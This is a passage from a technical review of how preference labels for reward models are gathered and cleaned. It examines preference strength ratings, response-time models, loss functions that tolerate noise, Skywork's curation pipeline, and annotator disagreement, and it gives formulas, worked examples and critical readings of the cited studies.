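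The gains seem smaller in DPO. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) added a margin proportional to the reported strength. With a reward model as judge, this version beat ordinary DPO on 50.6% of 800 prompts for a 1-billion-parameter model and 54.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The paper's full method reached 65.3% with the larger model, but it also corrects for response length and learns how noisy each prompt's labels are.

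Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels. Moving every label one step up or down the scale left the RewardBench average at 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. This is a mild test, because such a shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered the average to 80.4%, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. A random draw from seven labels reverses a preference three times in seven, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses only about 11% of them. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the result with a quarter replaced as matching the clean result, which is true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench. They didn't corrupt the labels of a binary model for comparison, so the experiment doesn't establish whether recording strength makes training more robust.

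### Whether strength predicts another person's choice

If strength ratings are informative, other annotators should agree more often with strong preferences than with slight ones. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3. They hid one annotator's vote at a time, kept the case only if the remaining annotators all preferred the same response, and checked whether the hidden vote matched.

| Average strength reported by the others | Hidden votes | Agreement |
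|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between the weakest and strongest groups is 3.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 4.3). In a larger part of the dataset, the difference is 4.2 points.

The perfect agreement probably comes from Nvidia's consensus filter, which keeps only pairs whose three remaining votes lie within two points of one another. Suppose two annotators both answer 2. The scale has no zero, so anyone who prefers the other response must answer −1 or lower, at least three points away, and the filter removes either that vote or the whole pair. A dissenting vote can remain only if the other two annotators both answered 1. The audit probably used the filtered votes, because its totals match exactly three votes per pair. If so, strong ratings would have predicted agreement perfectly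 even if annotators had rated at random. A fair test would need the votes from before filtering.

Khorasani and colleagues also note that the audit leaves out cases where the remaining annotators disagreed, and that it doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equally far apart or that ratings correspond to probabilities of being right. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides better evidence that strength ratings carry information. When people saw the same pairs again, they repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones. But the experiment compared people's choices with their own earlier ones, so a firmly held false belief would count as consistent.

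Strength is also different from confidence. An annotator can be certain that a response is slightly better because it has one fewer typo. Another may be unsure which of two medical answers is right, but know that the right one is far better. On the camping pair, someone convinced that water boils at 100 °C everywhere could honestly report that B is much better. That mistake pushes the scores 19% harder than a plain choice of B in the threshold example, and could push them three times as hard under the scaled loss. A company that wants to know how sure annotators are has to ask them separately.

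### Comparing strengths instead of rating them

One person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". A company can avoid this problem by comparing ratings only within one annotator's work. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, sort a group of an annotator's pairs by strength and train the reward model to reproduce the order. If the annotator reported a stronger preference on the first of two pairs, and the chosen responses lead by d₁ and d₂, training maximises

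e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1) × e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + 1)

The first factor increases with the gap on the stronger pair, and the second is higher when the choice on the weaker pair is correct. With a single pair, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

MultiPref's annotators called each preference slight or clear. Training with those ratings as the measure of strength raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test by only 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among each pair's four annotators instead raised it by 3.0 points, and matched the Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes four labels per pair, so this helps mainly when a company already has them.

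Annotators can also compare strengths directly. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. During DPO training, the gap on the stronger pair has to exceed the current gap on the weaker one, and the loss is

−log σ(stronger gap − weaker gap)

Training treats the weaker pair's gap as a fixed number, so it can't reduce the loss by shrinking that gap. If the camping pair has a gap of 1.5 and the weaker pair has a gap of 1, the push on the camping pair is 0.38, about twice what it would be if the label recorded only that A was chosen.

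Chittepu and colleagues took these comparisons from AI models rather than human annotators. In one experiment they derived them from the AI scores in UltraFeedback, and in another GPT-4.1 supplied them for pairs drawn from 5,000 preferences. The model trained with GPT-4.1's labels beat ordinary DPO on 62.2% of prompts according to a reward model, compared with 56.9% for a method that took its margins from the AI scores. But that model was hardly better than ordinary DPO at predicting held-out preferences, at 63.0% against 62.8%.

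When Chittepu and colleagues flipped 10%, 30% and 50% of the comparisons at random, win rates fell, as expected if the comparisons are informative. But one variant, which matches every preference with two weaker ones, predicted held-out preferences slightly better at 50% flips, where the comparisons contain no information. Its original advantage of about eight points over the nearest baseline may therefore come from the selection of pairs, as they acknowledge.

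They then made flips more likely when two preferences were similar in strength. A comparison stayed correct with probability σ(m/τ), where m is the difference in strength and τ sets the amount of noise. Raising τ from 1 to 16 didn't reduce either variant's win rate, which they interpret as robustness to annotator noise. But at τ = 16, a comparison is right only 56% of the time even when the strengths differ by four points. If nearly random comparisons work as well as more accurate ones, the comparisons can't be contributing much to the win rate in that test.

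The method could also take human annotators a lot of time. Unless they have just judged both pairs, they have to read two prompts and four responses to make one comparison, and the default design needs two comparisons for every preference.

### Response time

Annotation software can record how long each choice takes at no extra cost, and people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which *Time will tell* (2018) credits to the psychologist Roger Ratcliff. It assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence while deciding and chooses a response when the evidence reaches that response's threshold. The evidence drifts towards the better response, and it drifts faster when the difference in value is larger. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that without the response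 times, the model reduces to the logit model of choice, which has the same form as Bradley-Terry.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version. If v is the drift speed and the thresholds are at a and −a, then

probability of choosing A = σ(2av)

average decision time = a × tanh(av) / v

When v is zero, the average time is a². The total response time also includes a delay for taking in the options. The table sets a to 1, so the Bradley-Terry gap is 2v. The last column comes from Sawarni and colleagues' variance formulas for one pair judged many times, assuming the delay is known exactly.

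| Score gap | Better response chosen | Average decision time | Plain labels matched by one timed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |

Response time adds a lot of information when one option is clearly better, because nearly everyone makes the same choice but their speed still varies with the size of the gap. It adds nothing when the options are evenly matched. Simulations also show savings. Using artificially generated response times, Kaufmann and colleagues matched Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Sawarni and colleagues found lower error on artificial data and on pairs of AI-generated images, though they simulated the choices and response times for the images too.

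Kaufmann and colleagues found that real response times from people reading text in MultiPref were not a useful guide to preference strength, even though they compared times only within each annotator's work and grouped pairs by length. This may be because annotators also spent time rating strength, judging separate qualities and justifying their choices. Response times from a simpler task might give a clearer signal.

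Long responses would remain a problem because variation in reading time can hide differences in decision time. At 240 words a minute, two responses of 375 words take just over three minutes to read. If the decision itself takes 10 seconds on an evenly matched pair, it would take 8.5 seconds at a gap of 1.5 points, according to the table. A 1% change in reading time would be enough to hide that difference. Sawarni and colleagues note that the delay before a decision may depend on the text, and their method tolerates small errors in estimating it, but a pause or a second reading can add far more time than the decision takes.

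Annotators may also answer fast because they haven't read the responses. A company that treated speed as a sign of a strong preference would give these labels more influence in training. It can first check, on gold questions of similar length, whether each annotator's faster answers are more accurate than their slower ones.

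## Using models to find wrong labels and choose what people judge

A reward model can check every label in a dataset for very little money and pick out the new pairs that most need human judgement. Both uses save human work only if the model tends to be right where the labels are wrong.

### Drop, flip, down-weight or check

The basic repair procedure has three steps.

1. Train one or more reward models on the labels, or take existing ones.
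2. Calculate each pair's margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, and flag the label if the margin is negative.
3. Drop the flagged pair, flip its label, reduce its weight in training, or send it to a person.

In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For about 25% of the training labels, the models on average scored the rejected response above the preferred one, even though they had trained on those labels. In one of these pairs, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the label favours "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice.

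They also sorted the validation pairs by margin into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label each pair. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the original labels in the group with the lowest margins, 54.4% in the group closest to zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest. If GPT-4 is a fair judge, a strongly negative margin is good evidence that a label is wrong, but a margin near zero is almost no evidence either way. This is consistent with the proof by Luo and colleagues that one label per pair isn't enough to detect reversed labels on close pairs.

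The best treatment depends on the share f of flagged labels that are wrong. If f is below one half, leaving the labels alone is better than dropping or flipping them, though reducing their weight makes sense if f is only slightly below one half. If f is higher, then by the rule of thumb, a flipped label is worth (2f − 1)² of an error-free one. With 60% of flagged labels wrong, that is 0.04, so dropping the pair loses almost nothing. With 84% wrong, as in the lowest group, it is about 0.46. A new label from a person with a 15% error rate is worth 0.49, but it costs money.

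*Clean First, Align Later* compared dropping flagged pairs with flipping their labels, using five ways of flagging labels on four datasets. It trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each repaired dataset and scored the trained models' responses with a separate reward model. Dropping gave the higher average score in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Dropping a pair when more than half of six public reward models contradicted its label gave the highest average score on all four datasets.

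Some of these results are hard to explain by label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, dropping the pairs that all six reward models contradicted lowered the average score from 6.3 to 3.3. Dropping every pair that a majority contradicted, which includes all of those pairs, raised it to 8.5. Results may therefore vary a lot between training runs. On two datasets, a method that ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 most complex prompts had the highest rate of wins and ties.

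### Training losses that expect errors

A robust loss leaves the data alone and changes how each label affects training. The noise-corrected DPO loss, rDPO, assumes that every label has the same known chance ε of having been flipped:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded label) − ε × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

On the camping pair, the ordinary loss is 0.20 for a label favouring response A and 1.70 for one favouring B. If ε is 20%, the corrected losses are −0.30 and 2.20. When A is the right answer, 80% of labels favour A and 20% favour B, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.20, which equals the ordinary loss from a clean label.

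The correction works only on average. A wrong label for B pushes the scores 41% harder than under ordinary DPO, and with one label per pair, there is no correct label on the same pair to offset it. A model that can memorise individual pairs can also keep lowering the corrected loss by widening the score gap in favour of whichever response was labelled better.

Real errors are also more likely on some pairs than on others. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate ε for each pair from features such as the responses' lengths. In their method, FA-DPO, 1 − ε has the same role as a pair's weight in RW-DPO.

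They flipped UltraFeedback labels according to a rule based on such features, trained Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how often it ranked clean test pairs correctly.

| Method | 20% of labels flipped | 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| rDPO | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| FA-DPO | 78.8% | 78.9% |

FA-DPO had an advantage because the simulated errors followed a pattern it was designed to learn. In the paper's analysis, its estimates of the flip probability correlated at 0.935 with the true values. Human errors may be less regular, and a real preference for short responses could look like a tendency to mislabel pairs in which one response is much longer.

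SelectiveRM, the method of Pan and colleagues, looks for labels that contradict those on similar texts. It uses optimal transport, a technique for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of items. One set contains responses with their recorded ratings, and the other contains the same responses with the model's predicted ratings. The cost of a match is

distance between the two texts + mismatch between the two ratings

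Suppose a dataset has many responses about cooking at altitude, and one that gives water's boiling point as 100 °C has wrongly received a good rating. Similar texts have poor predicted ratings, and texts with good predicted ratings are about other subjects, so no match for this rating is close in both text and rating. SelectiveRM has to match only a share κ of the ratings, and it chooses the matches with the smallest total difference. It therefore leaves this rating out, and the rating doesn't affect that training step. The best κ is roughly one minus the error rate, and the company has to estimate the error rate.

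Pan and colleagues artificially flipped labels in three datasets of single responses. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error of the predictions fell from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063, compared with 0.066 for the best existing methods. A version that ignored the distance between texts achieved 0.065, so most of the improvement came from leaving out ratings that were implausible under the model. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors look systematic. If most labels wrongly favoured 100 °C, for example, the method would treat the correct label as the implausible one.

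### Skywork's two-stage pipeline

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines model checks with new human labels. The team collected 40 million existing preference pairs from public datasets and repaired them in two stages. The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Each round worked as follows:

1. A reward model trains on labels from AI annotators, called silver labels. The team tests it on gold labels, which people have verified using search engines and AI tools.
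2. The team uses the gold pairs to find similar unverified pairs. It retrieves up to eight for each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong. For a pair it gets right, the limit falls as its confidence rises, to four at 60% and one at 90%.
3. Several AI models label the retrieved pairs. Their instructions include up to eight similar gold pairs, with the human labels. Each model answers repeatedly, and the team combines the answers within each model and then across models.
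4. The new silver labels join the training data, and newly verified human labels join the gold set.

The second stage used the results of the first to check tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. If the prediction of the best first-stage reward model didn't match a pair's label, AI annotators chose the label, again using similar gold pairs as examples. Other pairs needed no new label. A further check used a "gold reward model" trained only on human-verified labels. A pair passed if this model's prediction matched the original label and either the first-stage model's prediction or the AI annotators' judgement did too. About 5 million pairs passed this check without new labels. In total, the pipeline kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

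The team tested the parts of the pipeline in a single first-stage round. Filtering by AI annotators alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing AI annotators similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points over plain AI labelling, so each human label could also improve AI labels on other pairs.

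Curation mattered more than quantity. Training on the 12 million uncurated pairs mentioned earlier produced no gain over the seed model. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the dataset, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Those 290,000 pairs came from the output of the full pipeline, so labelling an arbitrary set of the same size may not be enough.

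### Why flipping discarded pairs helped

The team also tried flipping the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back. The table gives average benchmark scores after all eight rounds of the first stage.

| Training data | Discarded pairs left out | Discarded pairs flipped and added |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered by AI annotators and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

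Without filtering, the score was 72.2. Flipping added 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it, probably because the guidance made the flips much more accurate. In a separate test, people checked samples of the pairs that different reward models would keep or flip in the second stage.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
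|---|---|---|
| Two earlier Skywork models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage and gold models combined | 86% | 92% |

By the rule of thumb, a flipped label that is right 92% of the time is worth 0.71 of a perfect label, while one that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.04. The flipped labels were more accurate than the kept ones. They may also have been unusually informative, because each pair contained a response good enough to mislead the original annotator, usually an AI model.

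This may also explain why *Clean First, Align Later* found that flipping labels usually did worse than dropping them. Its reward models had no new human labels to work from, so many of the flips may have been wrong. The Skywork team cautions that it didn't thoroughly verify the flipped pairs and that some of the discarded labels were correct.

### Choosing pairs by their predicted margin

Models can also choose which pairs people label in the first place. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the amount that one label reveals about the score gap is

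information = p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the label favours response A. This is 0.25 for evenly matched responses, 0.15 at a gap of 1.5 points and 0.045 at 3 points. Close pairs therefore teach the most if annotators are equally careful on every pair. But close pairs are also the easiest to mislabel. If annotators click at random on more than about 23% of evenly matched pairs and take full care at a gap of 1.5, the wider pairs are more informative.

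Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested whether close pairs are better to train on. They generated eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, which gives 28 pairs per prompt, and used the language model's own DPO scores to predict each pair's margin. Training on the pair with the smallest margin worked better than training on a random pair, and training on the pair with the largest margin worked worst. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the model worse. Spending more of the labelling budget in early training rounds worked better than spending more of it in later ones.

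Their annotator was a reward model whose labels counted as correct by definition, so it could not make more errors on close pairs. Results with human labels are less favourable. Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF training pairs by margin and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two tenths with margins near zero predicted validation labels no better than chance. The tenth with the largest margins wasn't the best training set either, because its model seemed to overfit.

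The two experiments measured different kinds of closeness. Yang and colleagues calculated margins before training the model on any label for the pair, so a small margin could mean that the model lacked the relevant information. A model without information about altitude might score both camping responses equally, although a person with a search engine could easily choose between them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues calculated margins after training on the labels, so a small margin is more likely to mean that the responses are alike. In one of their examples, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses are just questions about what kind of routine the user has in mind.

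The best pairs for people to judge are therefore those that are hard for the model but easy for people. A company can select pairs with small predicted margins and let annotators skip any they can't decide. Skywork's pipeline similarly looks for pairs like those its reward model gets wrong, gives priority to pairs with objective and uncontroversial answers, and discards pairs that annotators can't decide. Neither experiment compared small-margin and random pairs using human labels at equal cost, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

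### Comparing responses to different prompts

Another way to avoid close pairs is to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* shows that this widens the average score gap. In one of its examples, scores for the same prompt follow a normal distribution, and annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly. If average scores vary as much between prompts as scores do within a prompt, annotators label 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

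Cross-prompt comparisons also produced better reward models in experiments with 40,000 simulated labels. They helped most when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Randomly sampled pairs were about as similar as pairs chosen for their similarity, so the benefit could be common in practice.

These comparisons would be harder for people than for the simulated annotators. People would have to read two prompts and decide, for example, whether a good answer about boiling water is better than a mediocre poem. The simulated annotators used scores from existing reward models, so they could compare any two responses. But if a reward model has trained only on pairs that share a prompt, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change its training loss, so the differences between its scores for different prompts need not match any human judgement.

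### Routing pairs between people and AI

A company can also save money by having people judge only the pairs where they are most likely to do better than an AI annotator. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, AI annotators alone matched the human-verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. People without AI tools did better by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 points on subjective ones, which suggests sending subjective pairs to people first.

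The combined human and AI process with similar human-labelled examples did best, at 93% and 84%. But the examples came from the same verified set as the pairs being tested, so close resemblances between them may have helped.

A test of the finished reward model also suggests a division of labour. Skywork's AI annotators, voting together, scored 87.8 on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, while its best reward model scored 83.4. On a benchmark of human preferences, the reward model scored higher, with 79.8 against the annotators' 75.7. The annotators were AI models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, especially on correctness.

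Filtering by AI annotators alone added only 0.1 points to the reward model's score, even though AI labels look like better value than human labels. Skywork's budgeting example uses assumed prices of $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for an AI label. At those prices and the agreement rates above, the rule of thumb gives AI annotators 6.5 times as much value per dollar as humans on objective pairs and 2.5 times as much on subjective ones. The rule assumes random errors, so a likely explanation for the small gain is that AI annotators repeat the same mistakes across many pairs.

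### When a model deletes correct labels

Like the weighting methods described earlier, cleaning can reinforce a model's mistakes, because it may delete the correct labels that contradict them. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong in every part of a dataset. The reward model picks the right response for 90% of ordinary pairs, but for only 40% of pairs in a difficult tenth of the dataset, perhaps questions about physics. If the model and the annotators err independently, dropping every label that the model contradicts has the following effects.

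| | Ordinary pairs | Difficult pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels wrong before cleaning | 10% | 10% |
| Pairs dropped | 18% | 58% |
| Labels wrong after dropping | 1.2% | 14% |
| Labels wrong after flipping instead | 10% | 60% |

Dropping pairs lowers the error rate across the whole dataset from 10% to 1.9%, but it removes most of the difficult pairs, and those that remain have less accurate labels than before. Flipping every contradicted label is worse, because it replaces all the human labels with the model's predictions. Dropping or flipping only the labels with large negative margins reduces the damage, unless the model is confidently wrong.

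In Skywork's human checks, people agreed with 92% of the flips made by its two combined reward models, so at most a small share of those flips reversed a label that people would have defended. But the paper reports only average agreement, so one difficult subject could still contain many bad flips. The people checking could also have made the same mistakes as the models.

*PLC-DPO* tested for self-confirmation by flipping a known 20% of the labels. The method gave a randomly chosen flipped label a higher flip probability than a randomly chosen untouched one 73% of the time. The average flip probability was 0.47 for flipped labels and 0.20 for untouched ones. Untouched labels were four times as common, so they received about 62% of the total flip probability, though some of them may have been wrong to begin with.

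The method starts with a period of ordinary training. Extending this period from 7% to 30% of the run barely changed how well the method detected flipped labels, so early mistakes didn't seem to reinforce themselves. But a test that flips labels at random can't show whether a method also removes correct labels on difficult pairs.

Held-out human labels, which the company never uses for training or cleaning, can show whether a cleaned dataset produces a reward model that predicts people's preferences better. They can mislead if they contain the same errors as the training labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than models trained to resist noise on the original HH-RLHF validation labels, but not on validation labels from GPT-4. They concluded that the ordinary model had learned the errors in the original labels. Keeping only the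 validation pairs on which GPT-4 and the original label agree removes many errors, but probably also removes many of the difficult pairs on which cleaning could do harm.

A company therefore needs to check the discarded labels as well as the kept ones. In the example above, 98% of the kept labels are right, but so are 61% of the discarded ones, which an audit of only the kept labels would miss. As in an audit of the workforce, about 400 expert judgements on each group are enough. The experts should establish the answers from evidence, without seeing the recorded label or the model's prediction. The company needs a separate sample from each subject it wants to check for damage, because a random sample of 400 pairs would contain only about 40 from the difficult tenth.

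## When disagreement is a real difference in preference

Careful people can disagree about a preference pair because their tastes differ, as they might between a short correct answer and a detailed one. Most quality control is built on the assumption that each pair has one right label, so under majority votes, gold questions and reliability scores, a dissenting label counts as a probable mistake. When the disagreement is about taste, extra votes show how opinion divides, and a company that discards the minority labels loses information about its users.

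### Why four annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues believe *Diverging Preferences* is the first study of why people disagree in general preference data. One of their two datasets was MultiPref, in which four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. Each annotator either called a tie or chose one response as slightly or significantly better. Agreement between annotators was low (weighted kappa 0.268).

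The team counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The team then read samples of diverging pairs and classified the likely causes. The table shows the main causes, and a pair can have more than one cause.

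| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one unclear request, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. The model describes itself as a database in one response and displays a command prompt in the other. More votes can't establish which the user wanted, but a clearer request could.

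Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator errors. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask annotators to explain or repeat their choices. If someone clicked carelessly on a pair with one long and one short response, the disagreement would look like a difference in taste about length. The amount of disagreement doesn't show its cause either. If four annotators had to choose a response and each made random errors on 12% of pairs, at least one would dissent on 40% of pairs.

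### What a single score leaves out

Reward models largely fail to reflect this disagreement, whatever its cause. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored the winning response about as far above the other response on diverging pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual label instead of the majority label.

A single score per response can't show whether people are indifferent or divided. If two responses have the same average score, nearly everyone might consider them equal, or half might strongly prefer one and half the other. In both cases, a Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first response.

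Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score. A difference of less than 0.5 points between the two scores counts as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 points counts as a significant preference. If the difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, 68% of annotators would call the pair a tie and almost none would have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, only 20% would call it a tie and 45% would have a significant preference, half of them for each response.

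This model picked the preferred response in MultiPref about 66% of the time, as often as an ordinary reward model did. It was also better at recognising divisive pairs from their text. Given one pair on which annotators disagreed significantly and one on which they largely agreed, it identified the divisive pair 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and ordinary Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse. Another version, which predicts the full distribution of ratings, reached 65% on HelpSteer2.

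Later work on offensive language, hate speech and toxic comments also finds that text is only a moderate guide to disagreement. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, compared the predicted variance of each item's ratings with the observed variance. The best rank correlations were 0.31 for toxicity, 0.39 for offensive language and 0.45 for hate speech. The hate speech items had about 11 ratings each and the others only four or five, so part of the shortfall may come from noise in the observed variance. Zhang and Çöltekin also measured how far opinion splits into two camps:

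opposition = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

This measure of disagreement is 1 when half the annotators choose each end of the scale and 0 when nobody chooses one of the ends. Models often underestimated it on the most divided items, which most need extra votes.

A company that lets a model decide where to send extra annotators will therefore miss some contested pairs. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) tested this kind of targeting on three datasets of emotions in conversation. On two datasets, it worked better than giving every item the same number of votes, but it did not on the third, where disagreement was hard to predict.

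### Whether annotators have a preference at all

Ghafouri and colleagues question an assumption that both majority voting and the study of diverging preferences share, which is that annotators have preferences to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind first. The paper proposes four consistency tests:

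- The same annotator judges the same item at different times.
- The annotator judges two versions of an item that differ only in wording.
- The annotator sees the same two responses in the opposite order.
- The annotator judges different items that involve the same underlying value.

Someone with a settled preference should give matching answers. The first three tests can't detect when people interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, because each person may apply their own interpretation consistently.

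For the first test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. They found 44 cases in which an annotator rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, including one in which a person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 looked like constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show what share of all ratings lacks a preference behind it.

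The wording test used the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings within three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of these comparisons differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the average ratings of the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so some annotators may have seen a real difference in meaning.

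In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, both by rating each response separately and by choosing between the two. When choosing directly, two students gave the same answer (first response, second response or neither) on 59% of pairs. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time. If most disagreements came from settled tastes, students should have agreed with themselves much more often than with others. However, the change of format probably lowered self-agreement, because ratings can tie when a direct choice would not. If "neither" counts as compatible with both responses, agreement rises to 81% between students and 88% between a student's own two judgements, so some disagreements may still reflect stable differences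 in preference.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens when a company keeps only consistent annotators. For each PluriHarms annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

In one study, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict (harmful or not harmful) on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so filtering makes the verdicts stricter.

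The detailed results suggest a smaller effect. In simulated panels of five, 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) changed verdict when all five annotators came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when all five came from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 18.7% of prompts, so the headline figure seems to combine them. The 13-point gap is between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the average by only about 6.5 points. PluriHarms also contains many borderline prompts by design, and their verdicts change easily.

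More fundamentally, the inconsistency ratio doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. Suppose each theme has a mild, a moderate and a severe request. An annotator who rates them 10, 50 and 90 in every theme gets a ratio of about 1, which in the paper means no better than random grouping. An annotator who rates every weapons request 90 and every privacy request 20 gets a perfect score of 0. The filter may therefore remove annotators who make finer distinctions.

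Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, which suggests that the filter doesn't target a recognisable social group. It could still remove a real point of view along with errors, because the annotators it removes are more permissive on average. Li and colleagues found that differences in harm ratings are partly systematic. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while annotators who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. These effects are modest. Annotators' traits and their combinations explained about 7% of the variance in ratings, while prompt features explained 27% in a separate analysis.

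The existing ratings can partly test whether the removed annotators were answering at random or held a more permissive view. Random answers would be too high for harmless prompts and too low for harmful ones. Annotators with a more permissive view would rate both kinds lower than other people do, except where ratings are already near zero.

### Separating unstable answers from stable differences

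Repeated judgements by the same people would be a better test. Suppose each annotator has a personal probability of choosing response A on a given pair, and makes an independent choice each time. Then

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of the personal probabilities

Any two annotators could agree on 62.5% of pairs either because everyone wavers or because people have different but stable preferences. If each person has a 75% chance of choosing the more popular response, they also agree with themselves 62.5% of the time when they label a pair again. If 75% of people always choose one response and 25% always choose the other, they agree with themselves 100% of the time. One label per person looks the same in both cases, however many people a company asks, but a second label from each person distinguishes them.

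A stable difference between annotators can also come from a false belief. To check for this, the company can show annotators the evidence and ask again. Someone who changes their answer had made a factual mistake, while someone who accepts the facts and still prefers the shorter response has a different taste.

Repeated ratings of the same prompts by the annotators whom PluriHarms filtered out would settle what the filter removed. If their permissive ratings stayed much the same, the filter would have excluded a group with a settled view, but if the ratings varied widely, it would mostly have removed noise.

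### How consensus rules shrink a minority

Suppose 30% of people consistently prefer the shorter of two correct answers, and annotators are a random sample of the population. As consensus rules get stricter, the data reflects that preference less.

| Rule | Labels that favour the shorter answer |
|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 30% |
| Majority of three | 22% |
| Majority of five | 16% |
| Only pairs with three matching votes | 7% |

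The last rule also throws away 63% of the pairs. Removing annotators who often disagree with the majority could eliminate the preference entirely.

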